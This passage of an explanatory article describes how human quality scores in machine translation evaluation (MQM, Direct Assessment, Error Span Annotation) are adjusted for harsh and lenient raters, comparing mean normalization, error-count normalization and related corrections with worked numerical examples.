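# Rater normalization in human quality evaluation: adjusting for harsh and lenient annotators

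## How raters' marks become a ranking of systems

Rater normalization corrects human quality scores after an evaluation has collected them. When several people rate the output of competing systems, harsh raters give worse scores than others would give the same material, and lenient raters give better ones. These differences can change which system comes out best when the organizers average the scores. Research on machine translation has compared three corrections: scaling all raters to the same mean, weighting raters by the number of errors they find, and standardizing each rater's scores by that rater's mean and spread. All three start from the raw scores, and their effect on the ranking depends on how the evaluation produced those scores.

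WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, has run human evaluations of competing systems since 2006. A system is usually a translation program, but organizers often enter a professional human translation too, which raters judge without knowing what it is. The source texts are documents, such as an excerpt from a news article. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) divides each document into segments, the units that raters score. A segment is usually one sentence and sometimes several. An item is one system's output for one whole document. In the paper's English-German data, fifteen systems translated 181 documents, which contained 1,315 segments. This produced 2,715 items, and three raters scored each one.

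### Points for errors

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters mark errors instead of assigning scores, and a formula turns the marks into penalty points, so lower is better. The framework came out of two European research projects in the 2010s and lets its users choose the error categories and weights. Most translation research now follows the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) presented in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, still call the 2021 scoring formula the standard one.

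In this version, professional translators read the translation beside the source, with the whole document in view. They highlight each error and assign it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. A minor error would not confuse or mislead readers, but they would notice it and like the text less. Raters can also log neutral remarks about matters of personal preference, which do not affect the system's score.

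| What the rater marks | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (the whole segment is too garbled to pick out single errors) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error, except punctuation | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of the points for its errors. A segment with one mistranslated word that changes the meaning, two clumsy phrases and the wrong style of quotation mark scores 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1. Raters mark at most the five most severe errors in each segment, and a non-translation mark excludes all others, so scores range from 0 to 25. If several raters score the same segment, the evaluators average their totals. They then average the scores of all segments to get each system's score, and rank the systems by these averages.

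Freitag and colleagues set the five-to-one ratio between major and minor errors without measuring how much worse a major error is for a reader. They fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and kept 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. A different weight would have changed how much each disagreement about severity affects a system's score.

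Such disagreements matter because good systems have similar scores. In the English-German data of Riley and colleagues, the averages run from 0.81 for the best system to 2.96 for the worst, but three systems in the middle have 1.16, 1.17 and 1.18. A gap of 0.01 equals one minor error per hundred segments. The data has 1,315 segments, each rated three times, so changing about ten errors from minor to major would close that gap. The averages also mean little outside the evaluation that produced them. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports only a system's rank within each year's campaign, since raters, guidelines and kinds of text change from year to year.

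### A single number from 0 to 100

In Direct Assessment, raters score each translation directly. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues designed the method for untrained workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site (*Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*). The worker sees a correct reference translation in gray and a system's translation in black, and moves a slider to show how far the black text "adequately expresses the meaning of the gray text". The slider has 100 points but no numbers, only marks at the middle and the quarters. Workers see one translation per screen and cannot go back, which keeps a good translation from lowering the score of a neighboring one. Higher scores are better here, so a harsh rater gives low scores.

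The system's score is again an average. WMT made the method official in 2017, and in 2019 it typically collected 1,500 to 2,500 judgments per system where it had enough raters, according to *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020). The slider does not record the reason for a score. If two workers give the same translation 60 and 85, one may have seen an error that the other missed, or both may have seen the same error and disagreed about how serious it was.

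WMT has since moved to a hybrid called Error Span Annotation, in which raters mark minor and major errors, without categories, and then give a score from 0 to 100. The ranking is normally based on that score, not on the marked errors. WMT (2026) planned a version for 2026 in which raters see several systems' translations side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) had tested this arrangement on English-Japanese translations. Harsh and lenient raters are therefore a concern today for both kinds of score, often within one evaluation.

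### How raters differ

Raters can differ in level, meaning that one gives consistently worse scores than another, and in spread, the standard deviation of a rater's scores. On a slider, level and spread vary independently. For example, two raters may both average 70 while one uses the whole scale and the other stays between 60 and 80. In MQM, level and spread tend to rise together, because a segment with no marked errors scores zero regardless of the rater, and a rater who gives bad segments many penalty points has both a higher average and a wider spread.

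When raters mark errors, we can also check whether the marks are right. A rater's recall is the share of the real errors that the rater marks. Precision is the share of the rater's marks that are real errors. Suppose a translation contains ten real errors, and a rater marks eight places, six of which are real errors. The rater's recall is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent, and the precision is 6 out of 8, or 75 percent.

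Raters can have a high MQM average for different reasons. A rater with high recall gives many penalty points because they find more of the real errors, while a rater with low precision marks errors that aren't there. A third may find the same errors as everyone else but call more of them major. All three look harsh from their scores, but an evaluator would want to give weight to the first rater's marks, discount the second's, and perhaps rescale the third's.

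Even trained professionals are well known to differ in how harshly they score. Riley and colleagues plotted the segment scores of two English-Chinese raters, and the distributions are visibly different. Both raters had scored the same items, so the difference must come from the raters. After reading the annotations, the researchers suspect that raters seldom do the task wrongly, but that one may call an error minor where another calls it major. This hypothesis is plausible, and under the usual weights each such disagreement makes a four-point difference to the score.

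Freitag and colleagues report average scores for six raters per language pair, each with about the same workload and the same number of segments from every system. The raters' averages ran from 1.69 to 2.45 points per segment for English-German and from 3.50 to 6.27 for Chinese-English. These raters worked on partly different documents, so some of the range may come from harder texts. Even so, the range is large compared with the differences the evaluation was meant to detect. The 2.77-point gap between the harshest and most lenient Chinese-English raters was more than three times the 0.82-point gap between the best and worst of the eight systems. Raters also differed in the kinds of errors they marked. One English-German rater hardly ever used the category for awkward style, while another marked fewer accuracy errors and more style errors than average.

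Zouhar and colleagues found that two raters scoring the same translation under standard Error Span Annotation differed by an average of 15.9 points on the 0 to 100 scale. When the same rater scored the same translation twice, the gap was 5.9 points. Raters are therefore much more consistent with themselves than with each other, as one would expect if each uses the scale in their own way. The same problem arises outside translation. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5, and they object to plain averages because these mix the quality of the painting with each expert's use of the scale.

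Recall and precision are harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the real errors, so researchers usually compare raters with one another instead. Almaghout and colleagues treated one rater's marks as correct and scored another's against them using F1, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (a complete match). On WMT data from 2023, professional raters reached 0.51 when any overlap between two marked stretches of text counted as a match. When the severity also had to match, they reached 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Raters therefore often mark different places in the same translation, but F1 doesn't show which rater is right.

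Better evidence on recall comes from giving raters a second look. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, handed professional raters finished annotations to revise, without telling them who had made them. Raters who unknowingly got their own work back added new errors amounting to 30 percent of the original number in Chinese-English and 41 percent in English-German, and deleted only about a tenth of the old ones. Even experts evidently miss a good deal on a first pass. How much they miss seems to depend on who they are and how long they take. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, compared three groups on the same English-Russian translations:

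- WMT's own raters spent a median of 34 seconds per segment and marked 0.65 errors.
- A second group, following nearly the same procedure but with stricter entry requirements, took about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34.
- Professional translators, using a more detailed scheme, took over six minutes and marked 4.66.

Some of the extra marks may be matters of taste, but a fivefold difference under nearly the same procedure is hard to explain unless some raters missed errors. The groups also differed on first place when Popov and colleagues converted the marks into MQM points. The first group's scores put the human translation first, the second's put Claude 3.5 first (by 0.04 points), and the third's put a system called Dubformer first.

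There is less evidence about precision. In the re-annotation study, raters deleted 21 to 25 percent of the errors that a different rater had marked, about twice the share they deleted of their own. Riley and colleagues also planted false major errors on words that none of the three original raters had marked. The typical rater kept 9 percent of them in Chinese-English and 13.5 percent in English-German, but one rater kept 78.8 percent. Keeping someone else's false error is not quite the same as inventing one, but doing so that often is a reason not to take a rater's own marks on trust.

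### Why an average favors the harsh rater

Suppose every rater scores the same segments from both of two systems. The gap between the systems' average scores is the average of the gaps that the raters see. If a rater adds three points to every score, the addition cancels out because both systems receive it. But a rater who sees large gaps pulls the result toward their own view. In MQM, raters who give high scores usually also see large gaps, which is why, as Riley and colleagues put it, harsh raters will tend to dominate a ranking computed from mean scores.

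If a rater scores more translations from some systems than from others, differences in how harsh raters are no longer cancel out when the systems are compared. A system whose translations go mostly to a lenient rater will score higher than it would have with an even split. Graham and colleagues guarded against this by putting roughly equal numbers of translations from every system into each batch of work.

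A small example shows the first effect, and later sections apply each correction to it. Two raters, H (harsh) and L (lenient), score two segments, each translated by two systems, P and Q. The scores are MQM points, so lower is better, and the number of marked errors is in brackets. The example ignores the cap of five errors per segment.

| Rater | P, segment 1 | P, segment 2 | Q, segment 1 | Q, segment 2 |
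|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 6 (2) | 10 (6) | 4 (4) | 8 (4) |
| L | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 2 (2) |

H's 6 points for P's first segment come from one major and one minor error, and the 10 points for its second segment come from one major and five minor errors. For Q, H marks four minor errors in the first segment, and one major and three minor errors in the second. L marks only minor errors. These eight scores are too few to rank two real systems and only illustrate the arithmetic.

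Without any adjustment, P's average is (6 + 10 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 4.25 and Q's is (4 + 8 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 3.75, so Q, with the lower average, wins by half a point. The raters disagree, however. H gives P an average of 8 and Q an average of 6, preferring Q by two points, while L gives P 0.5 and Q 1.5, preferring P by one. Q comes first because H's gap is twice as large as L's. Whether it should come first depends on why H gave more points. H marked sixteen errors and L marked four. L may have missed twelve real errors, or H may have marked twelve phrases that had nothing wrong with them.

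## Giving every rater the same mean

Mean normalization removes the difference in raters' averages. It multiplies each rater's scores by a constant, chosen so that all raters end up with the same mean. If m_r is the mean of all the scores that rater r gave, and M is the mean of all the scores in the study, then:

adjusted score = original score × M / m_r

Riley and colleagues define the correction this way for MQM. It halves every score from a rater whose mean is twice the study's and doubles every score from a rater whose mean is half the study's. Using the study's mean as M only keeps the results on a familiar scale. Every rater's factor is proportional to M, so a different value would multiply all systems' averages by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

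In the example with raters H and L, H's four scores average 7 and L's scores average 1. The study mean is 4, so the factors are 4/7 for H and 4 for L.

| Rater | Factor | P, segment 1 | P, segment 2 | Q, segment 1 | Q, segment 2 | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 4/7 | 3.43 | 5.71 | 2.29 | 4.57 | 4 |
| L | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

P's average is now 3.29 and Q's is 4.71. Q won by half a point on the raw scores, but P now wins by 1.43, even though H still prefers Q and L still prefers P.

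Professional raters usually differ less than this. For Freitag and colleagues' six Chinese-English raters, the formula gives factors from about 0.79 for the harshest to 1.42 for the most lenient, so a penalty point from the most lenient rater would count 1.8 times as much as one from the harshest. For English-German, the factors range from 0.81 to 1.18.

### Multiplying or subtracting

An evaluator could also give all raters the same mean by subtracting m_r from each of a rater's scores and adding M. The choice between multiplication and subtraction depends on whether the scale has a natural zero. In MQM, zero means the rater marked no errors, and multiplication leaves it at zero. Subtraction would lower all of H's scores by three points and raise all of L's by three. The one segment in which L found no errors would get three penalty points, and a segment in which H found none would score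 minus three.

Multiplication is an odd choice on a slider from 0 to 100, because the result depends on whether the evaluator records points earned or points lost. Suppose a harsh rater averages 60, a lenient one averages 80, and the study mean is 70. Multiplication scales the harsh rater's scores by 70/60, or 1.17, and the lenient rater's by 70/80, or 0.88. If the evaluator records the same judgments as points lost from 100, the raters' means become 40 and 20, the study mean becomes 30, and the factors become 0.75 and 1.5. The harsh rater now counts for less than the lenient one instead of more. Subtraction gives the same gaps between systems either way.

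In video quality studies, people watch short clips and typically rate each on a five-point scale. Janowski and Pinson (2014), in *Subject Bias*, describe each score as the sum of the clip's true quality, the rater's constant bias, and random error. To estimate a rater's bias, they average all raters' scores for each clip, subtract that average from the rater's own score, and average these differences over all the clips the rater saw. Subtracting the result from the rater's scores removes the bias. Across nine sets of ratings, the biases typically ran from -0.6 to 0.6, so the harshest and most lenient raters in a study were more than a point apart on a scale with only four points between its ends.

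The procedure became part of an international standard. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) sets out the same steps as they appear in P.913, a recommendation of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. According to *History of ITU-T Rec. P.910 and P.913* (Pinson, 2025), the ITU merged P.913 into an older recommendation, P.910, once experts had gained confidence in the newer methods. The merged text, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (ITU, 2023), covers "subject bias removal" and significance testing. The ITU approved a newer edition in July 2026.

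Subtraction changes how confident an evaluator can be in a difference between two clips, but not the difference itself. Janowski and Pinson tested it on six high-definition television experiments, each with 24 raters and 168 clips, by comparing every pair of clips within each experiment before and after subtraction. In 2.69 percent of the pairs, two clips that had looked statistically equivalent became distinguishable. The opposite happened in 0.08 percent, and the other pairs did not change. No pair could swap places, because subtraction leaves each clip's average the same.

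Subtraction adds sensitivity by reducing noise. When raters have different levels, the scores for a single clip are spread out even if everyone agrees about its quality, and subtraction narrows that spread. An evaluator can get the same benefit without any correction by testing the difference between each rater's scores for the two clips, since the rater's level cancels out.

### How multiplication changes the winner

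The reason that subtraction cannot change a ranking, while multiplication can, takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose each rater scores every system equally often, though some raters may do more work than others. Let share_r be the fraction of all scores that come from rater r, and let D_r be the rater's average for P minus the same rater's average for Q. The gap between the two systems in the final table is then:

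P's average - Q's average = sum over raters of share_r × D_r

In the example, each rater has a share of one half. H's difference is 2 and L's is -1, so the gap is 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (-1) = 0.5. Because the gap is positive, P has more penalty points and Q wins.

Adding a constant to all of one rater's scores leaves D_r unchanged because it shifts both systems' scores equally. This holds for every pair of systems and every constant, even a badly estimated one. In the example, subtracting each rater's mean from their scores and adding back the study mean still gives P 4.25 and Q 3.75.

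If we multiply rater r's scores by a factor c_r, both averages grow by that factor, and D_r becomes c_r × D_r. The gap is now:

P's average - Q's average = sum over raters of share_r × c_r × D_r

The factor changes only how much the rater's view of the difference counts. The rater weight is the product share_r × c_r. H's weight is 1/2 × 4/7 = 2/7 and L's is 1/2 × 4 = 2, so L's view counts seven times as much as H's. The gap is 2/7 × 2 + 2 × (-1) = -1.43, which matches P's winning margin of 1.43.

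Any correction that adds, subtracts or multiplies by constants for each rater is therefore a choice of rater weights, as long as the raters score all systems equally often. Leaving the scores alone also weights the raters, each by their share of the work. Error-count normalization multiplies by a further factor. Z-score normalization changes the weights only by dividing by each rater's spread, because the mean it subtracts cancels. Throwing out a rater's scores sets their weight to zero. The ITU's video standard also includes a method that subtracts each rater's bias and then gives more weight to consistent raters. Li and colleagues proposed such a method because subtraction alone doesn't protect against people who rate at random.

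Mean normalization multiplies each rater's scores by a positive factor, so it preserves each rater's ranking of the systems. It can therefore change the winner only when raters disagree about which system is better, as they often will when the systems are close.

Since c_r is M / m_r, each rater contributes to the normalized average in proportion to D_r / m_r, the gap they see as a fraction of their own mean. H sees a gap of two points against a mean of 7, or 29 percent, and L sees a gap of one point against a mean of 1, or 100 percent. Normalization therefore makes L's opinion the stronger one, although H's gap is larger on the raw scores.

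Giving every rater the same mean can make the result for two systems depend on a third. Suppose the evaluation also includes a system R with garbled output, and both raters mark both of its segments as non-translations, at 25 points each. H's mean rises from 7 to 13 and L's from 1 to 9, so L's marks count only 1.4 times as much as H's instead of seven times. Q beats P again, by 3.46 to 3.69, although nobody has changed a mark on either system. This can't happen with raw averages, because P's and Q's scores don't depend on the other systems. An organizer who uses mean normalization should therefore check whether the order at the top stays the same when the worst systems are left out of the raters' means.

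Without an equal split, differences in how harsh or lenient the raters are do not cancel out, and even subtracting each rater's mean can change the ranking. In simulations by Riley and colleagues, mean normalization clearly made rankings more stable in studies without an equal split.

### What equal trust assumes

Mean normalization prevents harsh raters from dominating, which Riley and colleagues consider undesirable "if we trust all raters equally". That condition is the method's main assumption. The correction treats every difference between raters' means as a difference of habit. It also assumes that the raters received equally good translations, since a rater with unusually bad ones should have a high mean. Even the balanced workloads of Freitag and colleagues did not fully ensure this, because the raters worked on partly different documents.

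The assumption fits best when raters find the same errors and differ only in how they grade them. If H called every error major and L called the same errors minor, each of H's scores would be five times L's. Mean normalization would make the two sets of scores identical without losing information. The correction also works reasonably well if H upgrades errors at random, because H's scores are still proportional to L's on average.

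Raters can be harsh about one kind of error and lenient about another, and multiplying all their scores by a single factor does not correct for that. In the Chinese-English data of Freitag and colleagues, one rater gave almost twice the average number of points for fluency errors, such as bad grammar, but 5 percent fewer than average for accuracy errors, such as mistranslations. This rater's overall mean was 7 percent above the average, so mean normalization would reduce all of their scores by about 6 percent. Their fluency points would still be 1.8 times the average, and their accuracy points would drop to 11 percent below it. A system with accurate but clumsy translations would still do about as badly with this rater.

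The assumption fails more seriously when a rater has a low mean because they are careless. Suppose two raters each score 100 segments from P and 100 from Q, and mark only minor errors.

| Rater | Errors marked in P | Errors marked in Q | Mean per segment | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 200 | 240 | 2.2 | 0.52 |
| Careless | 12 | 8 | 0.1 | 11.5 |

P wins on the raw scores, averaging 1.06 against Q's 1.24, but Q wins after mean normalization, averaging 1.09 against P's 1.21. Each mark by the careless rater now counts 22 times as much as one by the careful rater, so a difference of four marks outweighs a difference of forty. A difference of four marks out of twenty can also arise by chance. If the careless rater had marked 8 errors in P and 12 in Q, P would have won comfortably.

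A factor of 22 is extreme, but smaller factors are realistic. The first two groups in Popov and colleagues' comparison differed about fivefold in how many errors they marked. If two raters in one evaluation differed this much but marked the same mix of severities, mean normalization would give each of the hasty rater's marks about five times the weight of each of the thorough rater's.

A rater with low recall can still measure the relative gap between systems correctly. If a rater misses half the errors in every system at random, both the gap and the rater's mean are halved on average, so their ratio stays correct. Doubling the rater's scores restores the gap to its full size. But the rater has also collected less evidence, and doubling enlarges the chance variation in it. How much weight such a rater should get depends on precision as well as recall.

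Low precision has the opposite effect. If a rater marks imaginary errors equally often in all systems, the rater's gap stays about the same but the rater's mean rises, so the factor shrinks and the rater loses weight. Mean normalization thus gives some protection against raters who mark too many errors, but it gives more weight to raters who mark too few. In the example, L gets a factor of 4 whether H invented twelve errors or L overlooked them, and the correction is sensible only if H invented them.

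### When a mean rests on few errors

Even when raters and material are equally good, the factor can be wrong because m_r is an estimate, and a rater would have found a different number of errors in a different sample of segments. If errors are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. The standard deviation is therefore 2 errors, or 50 percent, for a rater expected to mark 4 errors, and 10 errors, or 10 percent, for a rater expected to mark 100.

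Penalty points vary more than error counts because one major error adds as many points as five minor ones. In the English-German data of Freitag and colleagues, about one error in eight was major. If the remaining errors add one point each, the relative sampling error of the rater's mean is a third larger than that of the error count.

| Errors marked | All errors minor | One in eight major |
|---|---|---|
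| 4 | 50% | 67% |
| 25 | 20% | 27% |
| 100 | 10% | 13% |
| 400 | 5% | 7% |

These figures are probably too optimistic, because errors are not independent. Freitag and colleagues found that machine translation systems tend to have trouble with the same documents. A rater given a difficult document may therefore mark many errors in every system's version of it, while a rater without one may mark few. Fifty errors from two documents are weaker evidence of a rater's habits than fifty errors from twenty documents.

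Dividing by m_r makes low counts more harmful than high ones. Suppose a rater would mark four errors on average. Their factor falls a third below its correct value if they mark six by chance, but doubles if they mark two. Raters therefore gain the most weight when they happen to provide the least evidence. A rater who marks nothing has a mean of zero and no factor, but this does little damage because such a rater sees no difference between the systems.

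L's mean in the example rests on four errors, so the factor of 4 is very uncertain, but the new winner does not depend on its exact value. With the same one-point gap, Q would come first again only if L's mean exceeded 3.5. The gap itself is less reliable. It comes from three errors in Q and one in P, and the correction multiplies it by four.

This source of error almost disappears in a large evaluation. Each English-German rater in Freitag and colleagues' study scored about 7,000 segments and marked thousands of errors, so chance would move a rater's mean by only a percent or two, or somewhat more if errors cluster. Chance can't explain the differences of 20 percent or so between those raters and the average. The error is a problem in small studies, and in larger ones where some people complete only one or two batches.

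It also grows as systems improve. Freitag and colleagues warned in 2021 that rater noise could drown out the signal as translations got better, although they were writing about simpler evaluation methods than MQM. Current systems leave raters far fewer errors to find. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports that after just the first of five training steps, the model translated more than 90 percent of its training documents without major errors, according to an automatic judge that may have missed some.

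If one error in eight is major, a rater must mark about 180 errors before the sampling error of their mean falls to 10 percent. That takes about 270 segments at 0.65 errors per segment, the rate of the hasty group in Popov and colleagues' comparison, and about 1,800 segments at one error per ten segments. An evaluation large enough to estimate its raters' means a few years ago may therefore be too small today, even with the same raters and the same amount of work.

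## Weighting raters by the number of errors they find

Mean normalization adds the most weight to the raters who mark the fewest errors, whether they are lenient or careless. Error-count normalization takes some of that weight away again. Riley and colleagues define it in two steps: give all raters the same mean, then multiply each rater's scores by a value proportional to the total number of errors that the rater marked. A major error and a minor one count the same in this total. The evaluator chooses the constant of proportionality so that the mean of the whole study does not change. If all raters score the same number of segments, this gives:

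adjusted score = original score × (M / m_r) × (E_r / E)

Here E_r is the number of errors that rater r marked, and E is the average of these numbers over all raters.

The reason for multiplying by the count is Riley and colleagues' hypothesis that expert raters have "high precision but variable recall". If so, a rater with more marks has probably worked more carefully. The later re-annotation study fits this hypothesis, since the professionals who reviewed their own work added about three to four times as many errors as they deleted. But precision can be much lower in other tasks. Experts who checked raters' marks for *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found no error in slightly over half of them.

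There is also a statistical argument for weighting raters by the number of errors they mark. The standard way to combine estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. A rater who marks 400 errors has half the relative sampling error of one who marks 100, and so a quarter of the variance. The first rater should therefore get four times the weight, in proportion to the counts. This argument, too, assumes that the marks are correct.

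### What the two steps amount to

A rater's mean is the number of errors they mark per segment times the average number of points per error. Call this average a_r, and let A be the average number of points per error in the whole study. Equalizing the means divides by both parts of the product, and multiplying by the count puts the number of errors back. With equal workloads, the combined factor is therefore:

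(M / m_r) × (E_r / E) = A / a_r

The correction removes differences in how severely raters grade an average error and keeps differences in how many errors they mark. Riley and colleagues note that the method ignores differences in harshness that come from how raters use major and minor severities. These differences cancel out in the formula.

In the example with raters H and L, H marked 16 errors for 28 points, or 1.75 points per error. L marked 4 errors for 4 points, or 1 point per error. Across the study, 20 errors were marked for 32 points, so A is 32 / 20 = 1.6. H's factor is 1.6 / 1.75 = 0.914, and L's is 1.6 / 1 = 1.6.

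| Rater | Factor | P, segment 1 | P, segment 2 | Q, segment 1 | Q, segment 2 | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.914 | 5.49 | 9.14 | 3.66 | 7.31 | 6.4 |
| L | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

P's average is 4.06 and Q's is 3.94, so Q wins again, though only by 0.11 points. H sees a gap twice as large as L's, so P can win only if L's view counts more than twice as much as H's. The two views count equally on the raw scores, but L's counts seven times as much after mean normalization. That factor of seven is the product of a fourfold difference in the number of errors and a 1.75-fold difference in points per error. Error-count normalization corrects only for the difference in points per error, so L's view counts 1.75 times as much as H's, which is slightly too little for P to win.

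Severity still matters within each rater's scores. H marked eight errors in each system and prefers Q only because two of P's errors are major, compared with one of Q's. If the evaluator only counted errors, P would win with 9 errors to Q's 11.

If all raters use the same mix of severities, a_r is the same for everyone and the correction changes nothing. The careful and the careless rater in the earlier example marked only minor errors, so both get a factor of 1, instead of the 22-fold difference under mean normalization. The raw scores therefore stand, and P wins. The method protects against careless raters mainly by undoing mean normalization, and an evaluator could get that protection by leaving the raw scores alone. This may also be why the method brought little benefit when Riley and colleagues simulated studies in which some raters scored more translations from some systems than from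 others.

The factors are also less extreme than those of mean normalization. If every error is worth either one or five points, a rater's average per error, a_r, must lie between 1 and 5, so no rater's factor can be more than five times another's. The factors also vary less by chance. If one error in eight is major, the sampling error of a_r is about 9 percent after 100 errors, compared with 13 percent for the rater's mean.

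### Totals reward raters for doing more work

Riley and colleagues specify the "total number of errors identified by that rater", which depends on how much the rater read as well as how carefully. Suppose one rater scores 300 segments and another scores 100, and both mark one minor error per segment. They are equally thorough and equally severe, and their mean scores are already the same. But because their totals are 300 and 100, the correction makes the first rater's scores three times as large as the second's. To keep the study mean at 1, the factors must be 1.2 and 0.4.

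The busier rater supplied three quarters of the scores, so they already had three times the influence on the ranking. The weighting raises that to nine times. In general, a rater's influence grows with the square of their workload. This flaw is an inference from the published formula, and Riley and colleagues do not report it. It does no harm when workloads are equal, but they note that many platforms, including Amazon's crowdsourcing site, do not by default limit how much one person rates.

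Multiplying by errors per segment instead of total errors fixes this. In the example, both raters have a rate of 1, so their scores don't change. The combined factor is then A / a_r however the work is divided. An evaluator can also skip the two steps and multiply each rater's scores directly by A / a_r, where a_r is the rater's points divided by their errors.

### How much error counts vary

Raters can differ far more in how many errors they mark in the same translations than the competing systems differ in quality. The clearest case comes from *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar et al., 2024), which repeated part of WMT's 2023 English-German evaluation with newly hired raters. The comparison uses only the 2,027 translated segments that had results from every evaluation.

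| Raters | Method | Errors per segment | Share of major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual speakers | Error Span Annotation | 0.45 | 37% |
| Translators | Error Span Annotation | 1.00 | 32% |
| Professionals experienced with MQM | MQM | 0.53 | 33% |
| Raters in the original WMT campaign | MQM | 3.37 | 33% |

The original raters marked more than six times as many errors as the new MQM raters, but both groups called a third of the errors they marked major. If an evaluation used raters from both groups, mean normalization would cancel the difference in error counts, while error-count normalization would leave the scores almost unchanged.

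Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the raters themselves, although the new raters also used a different interface and saw the translations in a different order. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that presentation has little effect on the count. Ten professional translators marked errors in English-Korean translations, some in coherent documents and some in documents patched together from different systems' segments. They marked about 2.3 errors per segment, and the counts for the two kinds of document were statistically equivalent. The experiment did not compare interfaces, but its results make it less likely that layout alone could produce a sixfold difference.

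Raters who mark few errors can still rank systems well. Kocmi and colleagues treated the original campaign as the standard and found that the new MQM raters put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order, though they marked less than a sixth as many errors. Only about half of the new raters' errors overlapped with the original ones, so the two groups must differ partly in what they regard as an error, and not just in how many errors they miss.

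Popov and colleagues compared groups that differed in how severely they rated errors as well as in how many they found. WMT's raters called 34 percent of their errors major, while the group that worked under nearly the same procedure called 50 percent major, which comes to about 2.4 and 3.0 points per error. Error-count normalization would reduce the second, more thorough group's scores by a fifth relative to WMT's but leave the fivefold difference in counts unchanged. Popov and colleagues see no way to measure annotation quality objectively, so they list error frequency among its indirect signs, along with strict selection of raters, time spent and overlap between raters.

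Raters with similar training who work on the same project differ less. Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018), in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, had two annotators with the same academic background mark errors in three systems' Croatian translations of 100 English sentences. One marked 771 errors, 30 percent more than the other's 595, even though they sometimes discussed difficult sentences. Both ranked the three systems in the same order, so weighting the two raters differently could not have changed that order.

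### What counts as one error

The meaning of an error count depends on the rules for deciding where one error ends and the next begins. In their MQM guidelines, Freitag and colleagues ask raters to be as fine-grained as possible, so two mistranslated words count as two errors. If several errors affect the same stretch of text, the rater marks only the most severe. *SiniticMTError* (2025), a collection of translations into Chinese languages with marked errors, still counts two mistranslated words as two errors.

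Such rules leave room for judgment. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" uses a verb that means to type something in. The correct verb would also need a different auxiliary, and the rater marked both words, so one mistake was counted as two errors. In a similar case from Klubička and colleagues, a system translated "websites" as a singular noun, which did not agree with its plural verb. Under their guidelines this was a single error, because correcting the noun would also have fixed the agreement.

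Error-count normalization gives more weight to a rater who splits errors, just as it does to one who finds more of them. Suppose two raters notice exactly the same problems, but one marks each problem as two errors of the same severity. That rater's points and error count both double, so a_r stays the same and, after normalization, their judgments of the systems still count twice as much as the other rater's. Mean normalization would remove the difference.

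Each error counts once regardless of the length of the marked text, so a wrong word counts the same as a wrong clause. Freitag and colleagues left length out of the scoring because they thought it added little once severity and category were known. The limit of five errors per segment also hides some of the difference between raters, since a thorough rater cannot mark a sixth error in a bad segment.

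Errors with unusual penalties cause another problem. A minor punctuation error carries a penalty of only a tenth of a point but counts as a full error in the total. In Freitag and colleagues' English-German data, punctuation made up 20 percent of all errors. The mix of error types there implies an average penalty of about 1.34 points per error, or 1.65 without punctuation. A rater who skipped punctuation but otherwise worked like the average rater would get a factor about a fifth smaller, even though the skipped errors hardly affect any system's score. An evaluator can avoid this by leaving minor punctuation errors out of the count.

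Non-translation marks have the same effect on a larger scale. If one rater marks a garbled segment as a non-translation and another marks five major errors in it, both give it 25 points. But the first rater's error count rises by one and the second's by five, so the first rater's points per error rise much more, which lowers the weight of everything else that rater marked. Counting a non-translation as five errors would treat the two raters alike.

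Counting marked words instead of marks would stop raters from getting more weight by splitting one error into several marks. Klubička and colleagues used such a measure to compare three systems, dividing the number of words marked as wrong by the total number of words because the systems produced sentences of different lengths. But this measure gives more weight to raters who mark extra words around each error. In the data that Popović and Belz (2022) analyzed in *Reporting Scores and Agreement for Error Annotation Tasks*, evaluators often marked a run of words when only some of them were wrong. When Popović later labeled the marked words by type of error, she could not identify a type for 25 percent of those marked for changing the meaning and 35 percent of those marked as hard to understand.

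### Errors per word

Longer texts offer more room for errors, so an evaluator might divide the error count by the length of the text. Kocmi and colleagues point out that repeating a text would double its MQM penalty, and *LQM* (2026) divides penalty points by the number of words in the translation. Whether dividing by length also makes raters' counts more comparable is a separate question.

Popović and Belz tested this on English user reviews that three systems had translated into Croatian. Fourteen evaluators shared the work, with four marking each text. The four sets of marks covered between 3,282 and 4,310 words for errors of meaning, and between 3,380 and 5,487 for passages that were hard to understand. Popović and Belz then measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is full agreement and 0 is none.

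| What the evaluators marked | Agreement on number of marked words | Agreement on marked words as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of meaning | 0.705 | 0.567 |
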